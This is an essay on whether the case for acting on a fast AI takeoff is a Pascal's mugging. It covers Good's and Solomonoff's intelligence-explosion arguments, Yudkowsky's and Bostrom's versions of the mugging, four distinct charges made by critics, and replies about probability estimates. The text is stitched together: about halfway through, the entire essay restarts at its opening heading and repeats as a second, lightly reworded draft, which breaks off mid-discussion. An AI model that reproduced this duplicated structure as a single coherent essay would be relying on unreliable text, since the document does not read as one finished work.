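# Is an intelligence explosion a Pascal's mugging? Reasoning about very fast AI takeoff under deep uncertainty

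## The intelligence explosion, Pascal's mugging and the charge that links them

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Some researchers think one could begin within years, move too fast for the institutions meant to oversee it and end in catastrophe, and they want research and regulation to start well before it begins. Some critics reply that this reasoning is a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability dominates an expected-value calculation because the promised payoff is enormous, though finite. Critics have made versions of this charge since the early 2010s, but they don't all mean the same thing by it, and the standard reply addresses only part of what they mean.

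### Good's argument and the meaning of "fast"

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its usual form in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Alan Turing had come close to this idea in 1951, when he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Häggström, 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon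 instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). Good added the mechanism of each machine designing a better one.

The argument gives a reason to expect a series of better and better machines but, taken alone, no reason to expect the steps to come faster and faster. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a version with specific timings. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. Real hardware would reach a physical limit at some point, but a lot would have happened by then. If each doubling instead takes twice as much thought as the last, every doubling takes two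 years and there is no explosion.

In Solomonoff's version, better hardware drives the explosion. Much of the current debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code would drive progress while the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. This matters for timing because it wouldn't require building new factories first.

"Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, but writers disagree about how short a fast one is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant minutes, hours or days, while in recent work it more often means months to a few years. In both usages, a fast takeoff is too short for institutions to react. Eighteen months may be about as bad as eighteen days in that respect, given how long a legislature takes to pass a law, but the two should not be assigned the same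 probability. A critic who has days in mind can therefore put the odds of a fast takeoff at one in a million, and a defender who has years in mind can put them at one in five, without the two disagreeing.

### Expected value, priors and evidence

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin toss. If heads wins you a dollar and tails costs you a dollar, the game is worth half a dollar minus half a dollar, or nothing, so you may play or not. If heads wins you two dollars instead, the game is worth 50 cents.

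In the one-dollar game, you might think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the coin has heads on both sides. This is your prior, the probability you give to a claim before you count the evidence at hand. You then see the coin land heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin always does that and a fair coin does it once in 1,024 tries, so this result is 1,024 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying your prior odds of 1 to 99 by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91 per cent. The game was worth one cent to you at the start and is now worth about 91 cents.

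It is less clear where a prior should come from when there is no drawer full of coins to count. One formal answer, Solomonoff induction (named after the same Solomonoff), puts numbers on Occam's razor. It writes each hypothesis as the shortest possible computer program and halves the prior for every bit of the program's length. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 to reach even odds. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a writer on AI risk and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that this penalty is easier to overcome than it sounds. Someone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the exact sequence rightly believes in a result that had odds of a million to one against it a minute earlier.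 Yudkowsky also found the problem with this way of setting priors.

### How the mugging works

The trouble comes from numbers that are absurdly large but short to write down. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) used a notation from the computer scientist Donald Knuth in which 3^3 is 27. With a second arrow, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With a third, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes. The number in the story, 3^^^^3, has a fourth arrow. These last two numbers are too large to compare usefully with anything physical, yet a very short program can compute 3^^^^3. A hypothesis about 3^^^^3 people is therefore hardly more complex than one about 27, and under the halving rule its prior is hardly lower.

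In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars from you. If you refuse, he says, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

You do not believe him, and the rule partly supports your disbelief. For his story to be true, our world must be a simulation, its hosts must have almost unlimited computing power, and this man must be able to communicate with them. A program that specified all of that would be much longer than his sentence, so the prior probability is far lower than the plain English suggests. Yudkowsky grants this, but even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give roughly 3^^^^3. Paying five dollars starts to look worthwhile, because the stakes outweigh the penalty for complexity, and the mugger can always raise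 them by adding another arrow to the number.

Several readers objected that he might kill the people after you pay, or spare them if you don't, so the two possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly. One reader answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a slight difference is enough. Ignoring the mugger doesn't avoid the problem either. As Yudkowsky later explained, the rule requires you to add up every hypothesis, including those no mugger has mentioned, and if the stakes grow faster than the priors shrink, the sum doesn't converge for any act, including staying at home.

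Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger. He worried that an AI built to follow the rule to the letter would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger, and he invited philosophers to solve the puzzle. Pascal's mugging therefore began as a complaint about a formal method, made by someone who also thought AI extremely dangerous.

Bostrom retold the story in the journal *Analysis* in 2009. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called his version a dialogue between the seventeenth-century philosopher Pascal and "a mugger from another dimension". The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he proposes that Pascal hand over his wallet now and get back double the money tomorrow. Pascal thinks this unlikely. The mugger replies that if there is even one chance in 1,000 that he is honest, a return of 2,000 times the sum would make the deal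 a good one. Pascal objects that such a large return is even less likely. But he will not say that the chance is zero, and for any chance above zero, some finite reward is large enough to make the deal worthwhile. They settle on 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal gives up the wallet.

Bostrom's version relies on Pascal's own admission and the assumption that his doubts grow more slowly than the offer, with no need for a theory of programs and priors. That made the puzzle easier to tell, but it may also have blurred it. A thousand quadrillion is 10^18, which Yudkowsky complained in 2013 is far too small. He would readily put the chance that a random stranger controls the universe below one in 10^18, so the expected value calculation comes out against paying. Even an offer of 10^100 lives is manageable, because a story that takes more than 332 bits to specify has a prior below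 10^-100. The problem arises only for numbers like 10 to the power of 10^100, since nobody can claim that the mugger's story takes 10^100 bits to write out. The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so on Yudkowsky's account nothing at stake in it is big enough to produce the problem he named.

Both muggings differ from the argument they are named after because they offer finite rewards. Blaise Pascal's wager offers an infinite reward for belief in God, so it makes no difference how small the probability is, as long as it is above zero. The infinite reward also makes the wager easy to block. There are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if they all offer infinite rewards, no choice comes out ahead. That objection doesn't work against a mugger who offers a finite reward, because you then have to compare the sizes of the rewards, and his is larger.

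### Four charges under one name

Applied to the intelligence explosion, the word "mugging" can point at any of four faults.

- The event probability is minute: the explosion, or the catastrophe people fear from it, is almost certain not to happen.
- The difference probability is minute: whatever the odds of the event, the donation or career or law in question is almost certain not to change how things turn out.
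- The stakes carry the whole argument: take away the trillions upon trillions of future lives and nothing is left to recommend the act.
- The evidence is only someone's say-so, as it is with the man in the street.

These are separate issues. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent may still think that donating $1,000 would make no difference. A person can also believe the danger is real but consider the published probability estimates worthless.

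People have long doubted that an intelligence explosion will happen, but seldom as strongly as a mugging requires. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong by November 2011, is an example. It compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light helps only if its reach grows faster than the distance to the next discovery, and perhaps it doesn't, because each gain may need more computation than the one before. An AI without advanced nanotechnology would also have to get its chips from existing factories, through people who would ask questions. And if runaway machines were a common fate of civilisations, we might expect to see traces of one in the sky. The post finds most of the opposing arguments vague and doubts that the probability is "easily larger than 1%", but it never uses the phrase "Pascal's mugging". A probability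 of 1% is far larger than 10^-17, and a risk of that size would still be worth worrying about. Some of the post's evidence is also out of date, since it asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter replied that one now had.

The best-known use of the charge concerns stakes and difference. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote for Vox about a weekend he spent at Google with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where charity does the most good. He had kept hearing that reducing AI risk beat fighting poverty even if the chance of success was extremely small, because 10^52 future people were at stake. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints his reply, in which a wizard says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. If the wizard has even a minuscule chance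 of being right, the same calculation favors paying him.

The figure of 10^52 is Bostrom's estimate of the number of hundred-year lives possible if our descendants travel between solar systems and run minds on computers. If that picture has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the expected number of lives is 10^50. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, is then worth 10^30 expected lives. (Bostrom's own phrase was "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20, lower but still large enough for Matthews's objection to apply.) Matthews then asked where the estimate of the risk reduction was supposed to come from. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the risk of doom by 10^-17 or by 10^-66, according to Scott Alexander's count of Matthews's zeros in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). The gift would be excellent in the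 first case and worthless in the second, and Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which case we are in.

Some people did argue this way. Holden Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met argued mainly that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, accepted that Matthews had correctly identified what people at the conference told him, but objected that MIRI had disowned the argument years before. MIRI seems to have rejected an argument that its donors liked.

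Dylan Evans (2015) conflated several of the charges in *The Great AI Swindle*, a short essay for the website Edge. Defenders say that it can be rational to spend on AI risk "even if there is only a small chance of unfriendly AI", or only a small chance of preventing it, and Evans did not distinguish the two claims. He thought the calculations favored spending only because the people who made them had invented billions of future people, possibly made of software. He added that accepting the argument is flattering and that some people are paid to advance it. That is a fair reason to examine their evidence closely, but Evans did not examine it or say what he thought the probability was.

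The oldest version of the complaint about say-so comes from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, in a July 2012 essay on what he called "Pascal's scams". A LessWrong post linking to the essay quotes its central point. In a lottery with known odds, a one in 1,000 chance of winning a billion dollars would justify up to a million dollars' worth of effort, if you did not mind risk or delay. Szabo argued that a low estimate about the messy real world is nearly always low because the evidence is poor, and that it should not go into the same calculation as if the odds were known. He confirmed in his comments that he had in mind the "singularitarians", people who expect an intelligence explosion. His objection would still apply if they raised their estimate, because he distrusts how they arrived at it.

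People have since used the phrase more loosely. In *Pascal's Scams*, a later thread that walterbell posted on the forum Hacker News about Szabo's essay, one commenter remarked that a person who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 per cent is definitely not a doomer. An anonymous commenter then called a 1 per cent chance "exactly the pascals mugging doomerism". A stray comment is weak evidence of what serious critics think, but it does show that people sometimes apply the phrase to cases very unlike the original 3^^^^3 example.

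### High stakes do not imply low odds

The first reply came before most of these charges. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) recalled suggesting over lunch that physics might allow an endless future, and a companion asking whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. He had heard the same question whenever someone mentioned cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and a possible thousand extra years of life. In his view, the listener notices a big payoff, recognises the wager, and assumes the rest of it applies, including the tiny probability, without checking. He argued that the wager fails because the Christian God's existence has a minute prior probability and rival gods offer opposite payoffs for the same act, not because the payoff is large.

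The logic of this is hard to dispute, but a commenter under the post argued that it was unfair. An advocate who talks up the payoff but gives no probability, no account of how value grows with length of life and no list of drawbacks has left out exactly what would distinguish the case from Pascal's. Asking whether it is a wager is then a reasonable way to ask for that information.

By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted having invented the term "Pascal's mugging". He wrote that people had come to use it whenever a high-stakes charitable appeal made them feel mugged, even if the appeal didn't involve a low probability. He also argued that nobody worried about extinction should need to rely on tiny probabilities. If we live just before an intelligence explosion, and the future of the reachable universe depends on what happens now, we should expect to find plenty of middling chances to affect a very large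 number of lives, and these would take priority over the long shots. This argument assumes that an intelligence explosion is coming, so it gives doubters no reason to expect one. Another proposal, the leverage penalty, would lower the prior probability of any hypothesis in which so few people determine the fates of so many.

The reply needs an actual probability, and its defenders have supplied some. MIRI, answering Matthews, called it a common misconception that the case for work on AI safety rests on a very small chance of disaster. Ozy Brennan (2026), in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within the next decade. They gave figures like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then appealed to septillions of descendants. Brennan, if forced to give a figure, would say "maybe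 1%", which is about the share of people who have red hair and is not too small to reason about.

Those answers are enough to refute the claim that the people concerned reason from minute probabilities, but they are poor evidence that the probabilities are right. As Brennan notes, people who find the danger convincing take jobs in AI safety, and those who don't work on something else. In a circle where some people say 99 per cent, 50 per cent starts to sound moderate. The question was also about extinction, which an intelligence explosion might or might not cause.

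There is no agreed probability below which a risk becomes Pascalian. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* suggests that people should reconsider before dismissing a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as Pascalian, since Russian roulette does not become safe when the gun has more than ten chambers. (It describes the mugging as an offer of infinite utility, which is a feature of the wager, but its argument does not depend on that.) *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that even one-in-a-million risks don't qualify, because people routinely insure against them or act to prevent them. Yudkowsky is stricter in one respect. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he calls it doomed in practice to plan a life around a 1-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff, unless you have underestimated the chance. His example of that exception is Leo Szilard trying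 to get Enrico Fermi to take the fission chain reaction seriously. All of these thresholds lie between 10^-17 and 1 per cent.

So the reply answers the charge about the event well enough, at least when a critic has inferred the low probability from the high stakes. It doesn't answer a critic who estimated a tiny probability from the evidence, and who needs a response that addresses that evidence.

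It does much less to show that the difference probability is not tiny. A commenter on Brennan's essay who works in AI safety made the remaining case for the charge, which is that even if the risk is not vanishingly small, the amount by which a typical person can influence it is. One response is that people who are each unlikely to make a difference can make a considerable one together, and that it would be strange if this meant nobody should work on important problems. This response is persuasive for a research field or a government but less so for a single donor with $1,000. In both cases it assumes that the collective effort works, which has to be shown separately.

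Alexander challenged Matthews's numbers directly. To show how small 10^-66 is, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when, within the same second, he is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. The researcher has also just won the lottery for the second time running, and a presidential election between Trump and Sanders ends in a tie that day. Alexander roughly estimated the chance of all this at 10^-65, so a donation with a 10^-66 chance of helping would be ten times less likely to work than that. I think most readers will find this objection decisive, though only against that particular figure.

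## The intelligence explosion, Pascal's mugging and the charge that links them

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Some researchers think that one could begin within years, move too fast for the institutions meant to oversee it and end in catastrophe, so they want research and regulation to start well beforehand. Some critics reply that this reasoning is a Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability dominates an expected-value calculation because the promised payoff is enormous, though finite. Critics have made versions of this charge since the early 2010s, but they mean different things by it, and the standard reply addresses only some of those meanings.

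### Good's argument and the meaning of "fast"

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its usual form in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Alan Turing had come close to this idea in 1951. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) quotes his prediction that once machine thinking had started, "it would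 not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing predicted there that machines would overtake people, and Good added the repeated cycle of machines designing better machines.

Taken alone, the argument gives a reason to expect better and better machines, but not to expect each improvement to come faster than the last. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a version that specifies the timing. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real hardware would hit a physical limit at some point, but only after computing had become much faster. If each doubling instead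 takes twice as much research work as the last, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion.

In Solomonoff's version, better hardware drives the intelligence explosion. Much of the current debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, while the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. This difference matters for timing because a software explosion would not have to wait for new factories.

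"Takeoff" is the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and writers have meant very different things by a fast one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meant minutes, hours or days. Recent writers more often mean months to a few years. In all these usages, a fast takeoff is one that is too short for institutions to react. By that test, eighteen months may be about as bad as eighteen days, given how long a legislature takes to pass a law, but the two spans do not deserve the same probability. A critic thinking of days could put the odds at one in a million, and a defender thinking of years could put them at one in five, without the two disagreeing.

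### Expected value, priors and evidence

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin toss. If heads wins you a dollar and tails costs you a dollar, the game is worth half a dollar minus half a dollar, or zero, so you have no reason to prefer playing to not playing. If heads wins you two dollars instead, the game is worth 50 cents.

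Suppose the coin in the one-dollar game may have heads on both sides, and you give that 1 chance in 100. This is your prior, the probability you give a claim before you count the evidence at hand. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin always does that and a fair coin does it once in 1,024 tries, so this result is 1,024 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying your prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives odds of 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91 per cent. The value of the game to you rises from 1 cent to about 91 cents.

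It is less clear where a prior should come from when there is no drawer of coins to count. One formal answer is Solomonoff induction (named after the same Solomonoff), which gives Occam's razor a numerical form. It treats each hypothesis as the shortest computer program that expresses it, and halves the prior for every bit of the program's length. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million, and it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 to reach even odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that this penalty is less severe than it sounds. Someone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the exact sequence rightly believes in a result that they would have given odds of a million to one against a minute earlier. Yudkowsky writes on AI risk and is a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit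 that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He also made the problem with this rule famous.

### How the mugging works

The problem comes from numbers that are enormous but short to write down. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a notation from the computer scientist Donald Knuth in which 3^3 is 27. With another arrow, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With a third, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, already too large to compare usefully with anything physical. The number in the story, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow still. Yet a very small program can compute it. A hypothesis about 3^^^^3 people is therefore hardly more complex than one about 27, and under the halving rule its prior is hardly lower.

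Suppose a stranger demands five dollars from you. If you refuse, he says, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

You do not believe him, and the rule partly supports your doubt. His story requires our world to be a simulation, its hosts outside to have almost unlimited computing power, and this man to have a way to contact them. A program that specified all of that would be much longer than his sentence, so the prior is far lower than the plain English suggests. Yudkowsky grants this and multiplies anyway. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give roughly 3^^^^3, so five dollars begins to look cheap. The stakes outweigh the penalty for complexity, and the mugger can always raise them further by adding another arrow.

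Several readers objected that he might kill the people after you pay, or spare them if you don't, so the two possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly, and one reader answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, which is enough when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake. Walking past the man doesn't avoid the problem either. As Yudkowsky later explained, under the rule you have to sum over every hypothesis, including those no mugger has mentioned. If the stakes grow faster than the priors shrink, the sum does not converge for any act, including staying at home.

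Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger. He worried that an AI built to follow the rule to the letter would have no instinct to dismiss the man, and he offered the puzzle to any philosopher who could solve it. The mugging was therefore originally a criticism of a formal method, made by someone who also thought AI extremely dangerous.

Bostrom retold the story in the journal *Analysis* in 2009. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called his version a dialogue between the seventeenth-century philosopher Pascal and "a mugger from another dimension". The mugger, who has forgotten his weapon, offers to return double the money tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet now. Pascal doubts he will be repaid. The mugger replies that if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest, a return of 2,000 times the money would make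 the deal a good one. Pascal objects that such a large return is even less likely, but he won't say the chance is zero. The mugger argues that for any chance above zero, some finite reward is large enough to make the deal worthwhile. They settle on 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's version needs no theory of programs and priors. Pascal loses because of what he has admitted and because his doubts are assumed to grow more slowly than the offer. This made the puzzle easy to tell, but it may also have blurred it. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that a thousand quadrillion (10^18) is far too small to cause the problem. He was willing to put the chance that a random stranger controls the universe below one in 10^18, which makes paying a bad bet. Even an offer of 10^100 lives is manageable, because a story that takes more than 332 bits to specify has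 a prior below 10^-100. The rule breaks down only for numbers like 10 to the power of 10^100, since nobody can claim that the mugger's story takes 10^100 bits to write out. The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so on Yudkowsky's account nothing at stake in it is big enough to produce the problem he had named. Bostrom's version has no such threshold, and critics of AI risk tend to retell his.

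Both muggings differ from Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument they are named after. The wager offers an infinite reward for belief in God, so it works however small the probability is, as long as it isn't zero. The infinite reward also makes the wager easy to block. There are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if they all offer infinite rewards, no choice is better than the others. This objection fails against a mugger who offers a finite sum, because finite amounts have to be compared by size, and his is larger.

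### Four charges under one name

Applied to the intelligence explosion, the word "mugging" can point at any of four faults.

- The event probability is minute: the explosion, or the catastrophe people fear from it, is almost certain not to happen.
- The difference probability is minute: whatever the odds of the event, the donation or career or law in question is almost certain not to change how things turn out.
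- The stakes carry the whole argument: take away the trillions upon trillions of future lives and nothing is left to recommend the act.
- The evidence is only someone's say-so, as it is with the man in the street.

A person can easily accept one of these without accepting the others. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent may still think that a $1,000 donation would make no difference, and someone who thinks the danger is real may still find the published probabilities worthless.

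People have long doubted that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they seldom consider it as improbable as a Pascal's mugging requires. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which appeared on the discussion site LessWrong by November 2011, is a good example. It compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light helps only if its reach grows faster than the distance to the next discovery, and it may not, because each gain may need more computation than the one before. An AI without advanced nanotechnology would also have to get its chips from existing factories, through people who would ask questions. And if runaway machines were a common fate of civilisations, we might expect to see traces of one in the sky. The post calls most of the opposing arguments vague and doubts that the probability is "easily larger than 1%". It doesn't mention Pascal's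 mugging, and a 1% risk would be far above 10^-17 and still worth worrying about. Part of its support is also out of date. The post cited the lack of a learning algorithm that had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter replied that one now had.

The best-known use of the charge concerns the size of the stakes and the chance of making a difference. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews spent a weekend at Google with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where charity does the most good, and wrote about it for Vox. When he raised doubts, the common response was that working to reduce AI risk still beat fighting poverty, even if the chance of success was extremely small, because 10^52 future people were at stake. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints his reply, in which a wizard announces that humanity will go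 extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. If you grant the wizard even a ludicrously small chance of being right, the same calculation implies that you should pay.

The 10^52 is Bostrom's figure for future lives of a hundred years each, assuming that our descendants travel between solar systems and run minds on computers. If that picture has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the expected number of lives is 10^50. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, is then worth 10^30 lives. (Bostrom's own phrase was "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20, lower but still enormous.) Matthews then asked where the estimate of the risk reduction was supposed to come from. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the probability of doom by 10^-17, or by 10^-66, according to Scott Alexander's count of the zeros Matthews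 wrote (*Stop Adding Zeroes*, 2015). Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which was right, and so whether the gift was brilliant or worthless.

Some people did argue the way Matthews described. Holden Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met based their case on the claim that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, accepted that Matthews had reasonably identified what people at the conference told him, but objected that MIRI had disowned the argument years before. MIRI seems to have rejected an argument that its donors liked.

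Dylan Evans (2015) combined several of the charges in *The Great AI Swindle*, a short essay for the website Edge. According to Evans, defenders think it rational to spend on the threat even if there is "only a small chance of unfriendly AI", or only a small chance of preventing it. He does not distinguish between these two probabilities. He thought the defenders' calculations favored spending only because they had invented billions of future people, possibly made of software. He added that the argument flatters those who accept it and pays the salaries of some who advance it. That is a fair reason to examine their evidence closely, but Evans did not examine it or say what he thought the probability was.

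Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, had made the complaint about say-so in July 2012, in an essay on what he called "Pascal's scams". A LessWrong post quotes its central point. If a lottery with known odds gave you one chance in 1,000 of winning a billion dollars, and you did not mind risk or delay, it would make sense to spend up to a million dollars' worth of effort on it. But Szabo argued that a low probability estimate about the messy real world is nearly always low because the evidence is poor, and that it should not be used in the same calculation as if the odds were known. He confirmed in his comments that he had in mind the "singularitarians", people who expect an intelligence explosion. Raising their estimate would not by itself meet his objection, because he distrusts how they arrived at it.

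People have since used "Pascal's mugging" more loosely. In walterbell's thread *Pascal's Scams*, a later discussion of Szabo's essay on the forum Hacker News, one commenter remarked that a person who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 per cent is definitely not a doomer. An anonymous commenter then called a 1 per cent chance "exactly the pascals mugging doomerism". One comment is weak evidence of what serious critics think, but it shows that the phrase is now applied to cases very different from the original threat to 3^^^^3 people.

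### High stakes do not imply low odds

The first reply came before most of these charges. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) described a lunch at which he suggested that physics might turn out to allow an endless future, and a companion asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. He had heard the same question about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, whenever someone mentioned possibly living another thousand years. In his view, listeners notice a big payoff, think of the wager, and assume the rest of it applies too, including the tiny probability, without checking. He argued that the wager fails because the Christian God's existence has a tiny prior probability and because rival gods offer opposite payoffs for the same act, not because the payoff is large.

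This is hard to dispute as a point of logic, but a commenter under the post disputed its fairness. An advocate who talks up the payoff but gives no probability, no account of how value grows with length of life and no list of drawbacks has left out the information that would distinguish the case from Pascal's. Asking whether it is a wager is then a reasonable way to request that information.

By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted having invented the term. He wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that people had come to use it whenever a high-stakes charitable appeal made them feel mugged, whether or not the appeal involved a low probability. He also argued that people worried about extinction shouldn't need to rely on tiny probabilities. If we live just before an intelligence explosion, and the future of the reachable universe depends on what happens now, then we should expect to find many ways to affect a very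 large number of lives with a moderate probability of success, and no reason to pursue the very unlikely ones. But this argument only applies to people who already expect an intelligence explosion, and it gives doubters no reason to expect one. One proposal, the leverage penalty, would even lower the prior probability that we are in this position, as it would for any hypothesis in which a few people determine the fates of so many.

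The reply requires an actual probability, and its defenders have supplied some. MIRI, answering Matthews, called it a common misconception that the case for work on AI safety rests on a very small chance of disaster. Ozy Brennan (2026), in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within the next decade. They gave figures like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said one in a sextillion and then appealed to septillions of descendants. Brennan's own figure, if forced to give one, was "maybe 1%", which is about the share of people who have red hair and not too small to reason about.

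Those answers show that the people who gave them are not reasoning from tiny probabilities. This is enough to refute a claim about how they reason, but the answers are poor evidence that the probabilities are right. As Brennan notes, people who find the danger convincing take jobs in AI safety, and those who don't do something else. In a group where some people say 99 per cent, 50 per cent starts to sound moderate. The question was also about extinction, which an intelligence explosion might or might not cause.

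There is no agreed probability below which a risk becomes Pascalian. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* suggests that anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as Pascalian should think again, and observes that Russian roulette does not become acceptable because the gun has more than ten chambers. (It describes the mugging as an offer of infinite utility, which is a feature of the wager, but its argument does not depend on this.) *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* extends the point to risks as small as one in a million, because people routinely insure against such risks or act to prevent them. Yudkowsky is stricter in one respect. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he warns against staking a whole career on odds of 10,000 to 1, however large the prize, because such a plan will nearly always fail unless the true odds are better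 than they look. His example of the exception is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was trying to get Enrico Fermi to take the fission chain reaction seriously. By all of these standards, a probability of 1 per cent is too high to count as Pascalian, but 10^-17 is not.

So the reply adequately answers the charge about the event, at least when a critic has inferred the low probability from the high stakes. A critic who reached a tiny probability from the evidence, independently of the stakes, needs a different answer, based on that evidence.

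It does much less to address the difference probability. A commenter on Brennan's essay who works in AI safety raised the remaining objection that even if the risk is not vanishingly small, a typical person's influence on it is. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* answers the same objection by arguing that people who each have a poor chance of mattering can matter a good deal together, and that otherwise nobody should work on any important problem. This is persuasive for a research field or a government, but less so for a single donor with $1,000. In both cases it assumes that the collective effort works, which needs separate evidence.

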